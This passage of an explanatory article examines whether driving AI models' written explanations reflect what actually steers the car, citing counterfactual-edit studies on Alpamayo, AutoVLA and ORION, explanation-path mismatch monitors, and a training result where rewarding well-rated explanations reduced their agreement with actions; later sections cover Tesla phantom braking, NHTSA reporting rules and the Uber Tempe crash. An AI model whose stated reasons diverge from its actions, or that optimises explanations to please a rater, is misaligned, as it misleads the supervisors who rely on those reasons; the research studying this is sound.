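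NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 first produces a short explanation, such as that it should slow down because the car ahead is braking. A separate part of the network then generates a path using both the images and the text. NVIDIA mainly argues that writing the explanation first improves the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that produced only paths. On ordinary scenes the average distance fell less, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

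With reasoning, the share of 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, a difference of four or five scenarios. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is less than one scenario and well within the margin of error. The average distance between at-fault close encounters or departures from the road hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 km). The evidence that reasoning helps is therefore better for matching human paths than for avoiding other vehicles. Reasoning also delays the steering, because writing the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan.

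NVIDIA also found that a model's explanations can improve while its actions match them less. When the company used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that another AI model rated highly, their average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, that score rose to 0.85 and the paths became more accurate.

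To measure agreement, a program reduced each path to simple actions such as "steer left" or "decelerate" and compared them with the text. The comparison didn't test whether the text had produced the path.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves performance. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, training a network to describe pedestrians may help it detect them, even if the description has no effect on the car's path.

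Researchers can test this in the same way as the shadow. They leave the scene *x* alone, replace the written reason *r* with another reason *r′*, and look at the path:

p(path | x, do(r = r′))

If the path depends on the reason, it should change to fit the new one. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models. They replaced the stated decision with a different one, deleted the text, or filled its place with meaningless characters. A model might also react to a mere change of wording, so they measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it:

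Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

*D* is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The average changes, in metres, were:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
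| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing its decision, so the model seems to depend more on having some text than on what the text means. The text's content affected Alpamayo-1.5 the most, but only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

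A fifth may be reasonable, since a blank camera removes far more information than one wrong sentence does, but the distances are better evidence. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres, while one that keeps its speed covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path. So changing "continue" to "stop" should move the end of the path by up to 39 metres. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. Many of them concerned only a small sideways movement, so the average should be well below 39 metres, but 2.1 metres still suggests that the model often kept roughly to its original plan.

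Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, removed information during training instead. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving situations with written reasoning and trained several versions of a model on it. Each version normally received images as well as text giving the car's speed, past positions and route. The scores below are out of 100, for driving over three seconds:

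| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| No text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Full version, with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images made any real difference. The model planned mainly by extending the car's recent motion, which Cercola and colleagues also found in Alpamayo-1.5. When Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past sideways movement, one version planned a turn in the wrong direction in every sample they tested, even though its written reasoning still supported the correct direction.

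The result partly reflects the test. If a model that receives no images can score 92.5, the scenes rarely required images, so they could hardly show whether reasoning about images would help. NVIDIA reports that reasoning helped most in difficult scenes. Still, training does little to make a model use its reasoning if it can do well without it.

### When the words and the path agree

Checking that a car does what its explanation describes does not establish that the explanation affected the car's path. The two can agree because both follow from the same images and route instructions. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. But when Manalu and colleagues edited the text to change its meaning, the path changed little.

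Alpamayo-1.5 did far worse, with agreement in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), which is no better than chance. Some mismatches may come from how the researchers measured direction. They checked whether the path ended to the left or right of where it began, which can mislead on a bend. A road that curves right with a radius of 500 metres shifts 3.6 metres to the right over 60 metres, so a car that moves one metre left within its lane still ends up 2.6 metres to the right.

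Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by checking each path against the lane. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim. They first judged whether each explanation described the scene correctly, called for a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third failed, usually because they mentioned something the images didn't support. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Explanations passed in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

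Only about half of the 150 pairs (74) had a sound explanation that matched the path, out of 100 with a sound explanation. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the share on ordinary roads could be quite different. Also, one person did most of the labelling.

Of the 26 paths that didn't match a sound explanation, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that did (3%). A monitor that flagged every mismatch would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. This method works only when the explanation is sound, which an automatic monitor can't determine with certainty. The researchers' automatic versions worked better when they received the car's position relative to the lane, but false alarms remained common.

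Explanations can also be compared between runs. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), the NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or changes in brightness to the images from 1,996 scenes and ran Alpamayo-R1 again. When the explanation changed, even by one word, the path changed 5.3 times as much on average as when the explanation stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1). These figures appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of a path, so the difference at a typical point would be about 2.7 metres against 0.5.

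This is a correlation, and heavy noise could easily disturb the text and the path separately. Either one can also change with little or no change in the other. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased the path's average error by only 0.05 metres. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes causing collisions, while the stated reason stayed the same. An unchanged explanation is therefore weak evidence that the path is still safe.

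Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared Alpamayo-R1 with and without its written explanations. Its paths were 11.8% more accurate on average with explanations. To prevent explanations, the researchers limited the model to a single token of text, which they acknowledge is not a pure test of reasoning. A model that has learned to plan after writing a sentence may do worse without one, whatever the sentence means. AutoVLA's reaction to deleted text looks like an example of this.

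### How far the tests agree

The findings on Alpamayo-1.5 conflict somewhat. Yu and colleagues report that another study, *VLADriveBench*, also altered the model's reasoning and concluded that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes the car's actions, while ORION's does not. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 several contradictory reasons and found that its path stayed the same, but they did this in only one scene. Manalu and colleagues' edits covered hundreds of scenes and showed a modest effect. The best reading is that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning has some influence on its path, but often not enough to outweigh the car's recent motion and the images.

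In a larger test, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about what causes a car's behaviour in real scenes, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well the models predicted the car's path, which shows that good answers don't guarantee good driving. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the test can't rule out a moderate connection.

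Foutter and colleagues ran a harder test with rare hazards, using an image generator to add dangers such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded properly to the hazard in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but it did so in both, for the same reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

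Foutter and colleagues trained another model with an additional reward for reasoning that was consistent with the scene, its own earlier steps and the path. It responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of cases. That is about five scenes instead of three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so the low scores may be partly due to the unfamiliar images. They also point out that a model can pass every such consistency check and still compute its path without using the text.

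The written reason is most useful to an engineer as a hypothesis. If the policy's text attributes a swerve to a stopped truck, the engineer can rerun the scene without the truck. Manalu and colleagues did this with objects mentioned in the explanations from three of the models. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new paths didn't always match the new explanations. If the car still swerves without the truck, the truck probably wasn't the cause, even if the new text gives another plausible one.

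### What an explanation does for a supervisor

A supervisor can't rerun the scene to check an explanation. If they feel the car swerve and read that it is avoiding a pedestrian, they may stop worrying, as remote operators did when a status message reassured them. An explanation can therefore increase a supervisor's trust without helping them judge whether a movement is harmful.

Unlike a silent movement, a written reason often names something the supervisor can look for. If the text mentions a stopped truck and the road is empty, the supervisor has good grounds to take over. But the supervisor may not have time to read the text. At four words a second, a twelve-word sentence takes three seconds to read, more than twice as long as a drifting car may take to reach the lane line. A remote operator looking at a stopped car has more time, and so does a safety driver who reads the log after the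 trip.

An experiment can distinguish better judgement from greater trust only if some of the explanations are plausible but wrong. If they are all correct, a person who checks each one and a person who believes everything will make the same decisions. The test could use realistic examples from Alpamayo-1.5, including both its unsound explanations and the sound ones that its path didn't follow. Supervisors who had become better judges would take over more often in those cases and less often when the explanation was correct. Supervisors who had only become more trusting would take over less often in both.

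## How regulators and developers decide that a movement is low risk

Engineers can replay one wobble hundreds of times, but a regulator may receive thousands of reports of the same odd movement and has to decide whether they justify a recall. For example, on 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, into sudden slowing, known as phantom braking, in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

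### What NHTSA found

The drivers in these cases were using Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking separately because it always runs in the background and gives a warning when it brakes.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 incidents without duplicates. Typically, a car at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, unlike the stopped Teslas in some fatal crashes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

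NHTSA gave three main reasons for closing the case. The braking did not move the cars sideways, it did not shrink the gap to the car behind enough to cause a collision, and reports had fallen. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the case, but there were 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It concluded that there was "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again later.

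The point about the gap is plausible at normal following distances. Suppose the Tesla slows by Δv, and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a reaction time t_r. The gap then shrinks by

gap lost = Δv · t_r

If the Tesla loses 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 13 metres. At 70 mph, that reduces the gap from 31 metres to 18 for a car following one second behind, and from 16 metres to about 2 for a car following half a second behind. If the driver of the closer car took two seconds to react, the car would hit the Tesla.

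The outcome therefore depended partly on the drivers behind the Teslas, and also on the Tesla drivers, who cut the braking short. Most drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator experiment failed to do this, and nobody on board a Cybercab could.

### What NHTSA established about the cause

NHTSA did not identify a cause in its closing document. It noted that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also mentioned two software updates, in February and March 2022, to parts of the programming that affect unexpected slowing, but did not explain what they changed. Together with the drivers' reports of shadows, this suggests that the software sometimes mistook a shadow for an obstacle, which is a reasonable guess that NHTSA did not confirm.

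NHTSA therefore bases its judgement on the consequences of the braking and on the trend. This evidence mostly answers the first test of a benign movement, whether it raised the risk where it happened. The second test, whether the cause is harmless elsewhere, remains mostly unanswered, because a policy that brakes for shadows may also miss real obstacles.

The drop in reports doesn't settle this either. NHTSA notes that complaints had coincided with public events, including a recall, media coverage and the opening of the investigation. So reports may have fallen partly because media coverage faded, or because owners got used to the braking and stopped complaining.

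A developer can also reduce phantom braking by making the car less ready to brake. Suppose the software gives each stretch of road an obstacle score and brakes if the score is above 3. Clear roads score 0 on average and real obstacles score 5, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-curve spread. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 has this effect:

| Threshold | Brakes on a clear road | Misses a real obstacle |
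|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 6.7% |

Phantom braking falls by about five sixths, but the car misses nearly three times as many obstacles. Drivers would notice the drop in phantom braking within days, but they might not notice the extra missed obstacles for years, because obstacles are much rarer than clear road.

Nobody outside Tesla knows whether its updates did anything like this. In July 2026, soon after closing PE22002, NHTSA asked a similar question about Tesla's visibility monitor while investigating crashes in glare and dust.

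### No collisions in 25,900 events

A record of 25,900 incidents without a collision sounds like strong evidence of safety. To see how strong, let *p* be the chance that one phantom braking event causes a collision. If the events are independent and all carry the same risk, the chance of no collision in *n* events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that still gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies

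(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With *n* = 25,900, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3/25,900, or about 1 collision in 8,600 events.

This limit is well below the 0.1% threshold used earlier for taking over, but the two are not comparable, because most of these drivers acted and the threshold applies to the chance of a crash if the supervisor does nothing.

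The limit also allows for many collisions across a whole fleet. If each of the 695,000 cars braked for nothing once a month, there would be 8.3 million events a year, and a rate of 1 in 8,600 would mean almost 1,000 collisions. The true rate is probably far lower, because NHTSA would probably have heard of some of those collisions, but the 25,900 incidents alone aren't enough to show that.

Complaints also don't fit the assumptions behind the rule. The incidents are not independent, since NHTSA counts only 3,547 different cars. If that figure covers all the incidents, each car had about seven, often perhaps with the same driver on the same road. A standard correction replaces *n* with an effective number of events:

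n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of incidents per car, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of incidents in the same car. With *m* = 7.3 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the limit rises to about 1 in 5,300. If incidents in the same car always ended the same way (ρ = 1), the limit would be about 1 in 1,200.

The incidents also don't all carry the same risk. Suppose 1% of them, or 259, happened with a lorry close behind. The limit for those incidents alone is 3/259, or about 1 in 86. The overall average could look safe even if braking in front of a lorry were very dangerous.

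Most drivers won't file a complaint about a mild slowdown, so the real number of events is probably much larger than 25,900, which makes the risk per event look higher than it is. Missing collisions would make it look lower. After a rear-end collision, the police and insurers may blame the driver behind, and the Tesla's owner may never think of it as phantom braking. A single missed collision would raise the upper limit on the risk per event from about 1 in 8,600 to 1 in 5,500.

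Software updates create another problem, because incidents recorded before an update involve the old software. Most of the complaints probably date from before FSD became a single network in 2024. NHTSA counted only 67 incidents from the start of 2024 until it closed the case. With no collisions in those 67 incidents, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 1 in 22 incidents.

Total risk falls if phantom braking becomes rarer and each event is no worse than before. The drop in reports doesn't mean that the braking became more dangerous, but it also can't show that each event is as mild as it was in 2022. A developer who wants to keep relying on the old record needs separate evidence that the update made the same kind of braking rarer, rather than replacing it with another kind.

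### Sorting complaints about "brake stabbing"

Developers also have to decide whether unexplained movements are low risk with each new version, usually in less time than regulators have. In Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*, Lambert reported that many drivers of FSD version 14 had noticed more "brake stabbing", in which the car seems to hesitate, pressing and releasing the brake in quick succession. Some cars also pulled over for no apparent reason. Lambert thought the software sometimes mistook other vehicles' turn signals for emergency lights.

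Tesla doesn't publish how it sorts such reports. One sensible way is to ask first how dangerous the movement is in traffic, then what could cause it and where else the same cause could affect the car. Turn signals are the suspected cue for the unexpected stops, so engineers can replay those scenes with the signals removed. If the car no longer pulls over, they can test whether other flashing lights have the same effect.

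Brake stabbing is harder to judge because it has several possible causes. The policy may be switching between a plan to go and a plan to wait. The brakes may respond too late, so the car slows too much, releases the brakes and has to slow again. Or the network may detect an object in one image and lose it in the next.

As with a wobbling wheel, the car's logs can help distinguish plan switching from delay. Plan scores that cross before each pedal press suggest switching, while presses in a regular rhythm suggest delay. If the network keeps losing an object, the presses should follow the object's appearances and disappearances.

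The choice of fix depends on the answer. Limiting how quickly the car can reapply the brake would probably stop the complaints in all three cases. But like smoothed steering, it could hide plan switching without stopping it, and the car might creep into a junction when it should be waiting.

Within about a month of the first release, Tesla was sending owners version 14.1.4, and Lambert expected later updates to bring significant improvements. Such frequent fixes can help drivers, but they leave outsiders little time to measure the effect of each one. Suppose drivers record 20 episodes of brake stabbing in 2,000 miles before an update and 10 in the next 2,000 miles. Even if the update changed nothing, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If another update arrives the following week, drivers have to start the count again.

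Lambert's own figures have this problem. His crowdsourced data cover just over 4,000 miles, with an average of 732 miles between critical disengagements (takeovers for safety reasons), or about six disengagements in total. With so few, the true average could be anywhere from about 340 to 2,000 miles. That range includes both the roughly 400 miles he gives for version 13 and the 800 to 1,200 he had expected for version 14, so the data can't show whether version 14 was better than version 13 or worse than he had hoped.

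Tesla has a much larger fleet and could answer such questions within days. But counting takeovers would miss any brake stabbing that drivers put up with, so Tesla would need to search the braking commands directly.

### Which movements companies have to report

US companies have to report certain crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A self-driving car counts as involved even if it touches nothing, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two cars behind it. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

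The duties are lighter for Level 2 systems, such as the FSD in owners' cars, than for *automated driving systems* (Levels 3 to 5), which do all of the driving at least under some conditions. California has its own rules for Levels 3 to 5 but excludes systems that need constant human monitoring, according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The table shows how the rules apply to some examples:

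| Event | NHTSA, Level 2 | NHTSA, Levels 3–5 | California, Levels 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment or an injured cyclist | Within five days | Within five days | Yes |
| Car brakes for nothing and gets hit from behind, with $5,000 of damage but no injury, airbag deployment or tow | No | Monthly | Yes |
| Car scrapes a post, with $500 of damage | No | Monthly | Yes |
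| Car brakes hard for nothing, no crash | No | No | Only during testing, above a threshold |
| Test driver corrects a swerve, no crash or system failure | No | No | No |
| Steering wheel wobbles, car stays in lane | No | No | No |

The second row applies to the phantom braking investigated in PE22002. Such an event in an owner's Tesla could cause an expensive collision that no one has to report under the order. NHTSA would have to learn of it from a complaint, the press or Tesla's answers to its questions.

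When NHTSA sought comments on renewing its reporting order, some people asked it to change the requirements. The agency kept the order as it was, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA also relies on owners' complaints and media reports.

Reporting places a real burden on companies. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and that the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year. At that rate, reports on the 25,900 phantom braking incidents would have taken 51,800 hours, spread over several years. But the two-hour estimate includes time for an engineer, managers and a lawyer. A car can record a hard stop automatically, and a company could send a monthly file of such events in much less time.

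The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, companies testing self-driving cars must now report a braking event if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. The report must include the location, the speed lost and the type of object that the system perceived as the trigger.

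Most phantom braking of the kind in PE22002 would probably stay below this threshold. The average deceleration, in metres per second squared, is:

| Speed lost | Over 1 second | Over 2 seconds | Over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 15 mph | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 mph | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Only two of the nine averages exceed 5 metres per second squared, although braking with a lower average may briefly go above that. Brake stabbing could go entirely uncounted, because a press that slows the car at 6 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds is too short and reduces its speed by only 1.8 metres per second. Ten such presses in a row would still not count as a braking event.

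The trigger field could be the most useful part of the report because it concerns the cause. If a company often reports that its cars braked for no object, or for one that wasn't there, the DMV has a reason to ask further questions. But a learned policy doesn't record why it braked, so the developer may have to fill in the field from a separate detector or the network's own description, either of which may not give the real cause.

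The new rules also dropped the annual reports on *disengagements*, in which companies had to list each time a test driver took over for safety or the technology failed. These reports were a poor measure of safety, but they created an official record when a driver took over after a strange swerve. Companies now have to report takeovers in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving. If the policy swerves while every component is working normally, a company could reasonably decide that nothing has malfunctioned.

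Under either set of rules, therefore, a harmless wobble is not routinely reported to regulators. It can still enter the record if someone complains or posts a video, as happened after the Austin ride. In California, the DMV can also demand information about "risky vehicle behavior", and since 1 July 2026 police officers can issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an alleged traffic violation, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Driving straight from a left-turn lane into oncoming traffic could lead to such a notice if an officer saw it, but a wobbling steering wheel would not if the car stayed in its lane.

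### Counting warning signs before crashes

Crashes are too rare to be the only measure of risk during testing. California requires at least 50,000 test miles before a company can apply to deploy an ordinary-sized self-driving car. A fault that causes one crash every 100,000 miles on average has a 61% chance of causing no crashes in 50,000 miles.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a *safety case*. A late draft of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. California now requires one for deployment. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators* to check the claims in that argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the developer has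 to investigate, even if nobody was hurt.

For example, a developer might claim that plan switching causes less than one crash per million miles. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million miles without such a crash to show this from crashes alone. The developer could instead count *late switches*, in which the policy changes its plan when the car no longer has room to complete either plan comfortably. If at most one late switch in 1,000 leads to a crash, the claim holds as long as there is less than one late switch per 1,000 miles. Suppose the cars make 20 late switches in 50,000 miles. The 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is 29, or about 0.6 per 1,000 miles, which is below the threshold.

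The figure of one in 1,000 is difficult to establish. To support it from road driving alone, the developer would need about 3,000 late switches without a crash, which would take 7.5 million miles at this rate. In practice, the figure has to come from a simulator, where engineers can repeat late switches in front of different traffic. Each update may change the figure, so developers have to recheck it.

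An indicator that counts hard braking would detect sharp phantom braking but not a policy that drives smoothly towards an obstacle it has failed to respond to. To detect that failure, the developer needs an indicator based on altered scenes, such as how often the car brakes for a shadow with no obstacle and how often it fails to brake for an obstacle with no shadow. Tracking both rates would show whether a fix for phantom braking had made the car miss more obstacles.

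NHTSA may eventually adopt something similar. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on automated driving systems that would identify metrics for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. As described, the rule would not cover Level 2 systems such as the FSD in owners' cars.

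## What it costs to dismiss a movement, and to react to every one

Software that keeps a car from braking unnecessarily can also delay its braking for a person. Uber's test cars had such software when one hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

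### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system and one operator, who sat in the driver's seat. It was travelling at about 45 mph on a lit road. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
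| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

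Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new, stationary object or, after tracking her briefly, as traffic moving along the next lane. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed.

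### How hard braking came to count as a nuisance

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and limited jerk, the rate at which the braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began. Uber called this *action suppression* and told the NTSB that it used the delay because false alarms might otherwise have caused needless extreme manoeuvres.

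After the one-second wait, the car braked hard only if braking within the limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, and it never braked hard just to soften an impact. But the software declared an emergency only when braking within the limits was already too weak to prevent a crash, and waiting a second usually makes a crash harder to avoid. The car would therefore seldom have braked hard in a real emergency unless the danger had lessened on its own.

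In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much the lost second mattered. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 30 mph, because the jerk limit meant that full braking took more than a second to build up. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20. With that limit and no suppression, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, with a third of the energy of the actual impact. She would also have had about 0.3 seconds more to walk clear.

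The suppression worsened the effects of the late detection but didn't cause it, and recognising her earlier would have helped more. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within the original limits.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining this with not braking when a crash was already unavoidable, and to doing so without enough other safeguards.

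### The backups that were missing

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. This was to prevent conflicts between the two systems, not nuisance braking. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake unit couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so this is a best case, but in a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the factory system also avoided hitting the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

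The remaining backup was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

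Uber's design relied on the operator most during the second in which it suppressed braking. Yet it gave her no audible warning then, and the lack of braking removed the jolt that might have made her look up.

Investigators could reconstruct the table above because Uber's system was modular rather than end-to-end. An end-to-end policy may have no classifications to reset and no written one-second rule, but its developer must still trade off needless braking against late braking. A filter on the policy's output can delay braking much as Uber's rule did. A training reward that penalises hard braking could also train a policy to delay it, and engineers would then have no explicit rule to find and delete.

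### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

At about 9:25 pm on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. One lorry changed lanes to avoid it. Another veered but hit the back of the Tesla, whose 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol didn't know why the car had stopped, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025).

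At about 3 am on 31 October, a Ford F-350 pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Model 3's driver also died. The weather was clear, according to Phonandroid's *Une Tesla pile sur l'autoroute et tue son conducteur*.

The first news reports didn't mention driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* and a second article on the Mesa crash made the connection by matching the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. The Florida match is based on the place, the car's model and year, the death, and a time within minutes of the one police gave. In both reports to NHTSA, Tesla gave the car's speed as 0 mph and the driver assistance status as "Verified Engaged". It withheld its description of the crash and the software version, so the public can't tell whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

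"Verified Engaged" means that Tesla confirmed the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact. The system may not have been in control at the decisive moment, as UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* points out about a later crash in New Jersey. A car slowing from 65 mph at 2.5 metres per second squared stops in about 12 seconds, so either driver could have switched the system off and stopped the car within those 30 seconds.

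There are at least three possible explanations. The system may have braked for nothing, the driver may have had a medical emergency, or the car may have stopped by design. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* notes that FSD makes a controlled stop if a driver keeps ignoring its warnings to pay attention. If that happened, the car responded to an unresponsive driver as intended, but in a place where stopping was deadly.

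These crashes differ in two ways from the cases in PE22002, the phantom braking investigation that NHTSA closed in June 2026. The investigation covered 2021 and 2022 cars, while both crashes involved 2020 cars. The cars in the investigation typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph, so a car that started at 65 mph would still be doing at least 45.

The second difference is weaker than it looks. NHTSA found that drivers typically ended the slowing by pressing the accelerator, so its data can't show how far the cars would have slowed otherwise. Phantom braking could therefore have stopped a car completely if the driver was asleep or unconscious, though there is no direct evidence that this happened in either crash.

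Two such similar crashes in one month could be a coincidence, though Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* calls the resemblance troubling. A search through many reports can turn up similar pairs by chance, and Electrek found these two by searching a large set specifically for unexplained fatal crashes. By November 2026 its database held 4,669 Tesla reports, 69 of them fatal, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*.

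No authority has published a cause for either stop. Tesla holds recorder and telemetry data for both cars, and video from the Mesa car. Those records should show whether the driver or the software slowed each car, and whether the software had first warned the driver to pay attention.

### Normalisation of deviance

People often attribute disasters that follow a run of harmless warnings to *normalisation of deviance*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses this term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the gradual process by which an organisation comes to accept a fault because it has not yet caused harm.

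Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, failed. NASA had known of problems with the seals for years. Engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

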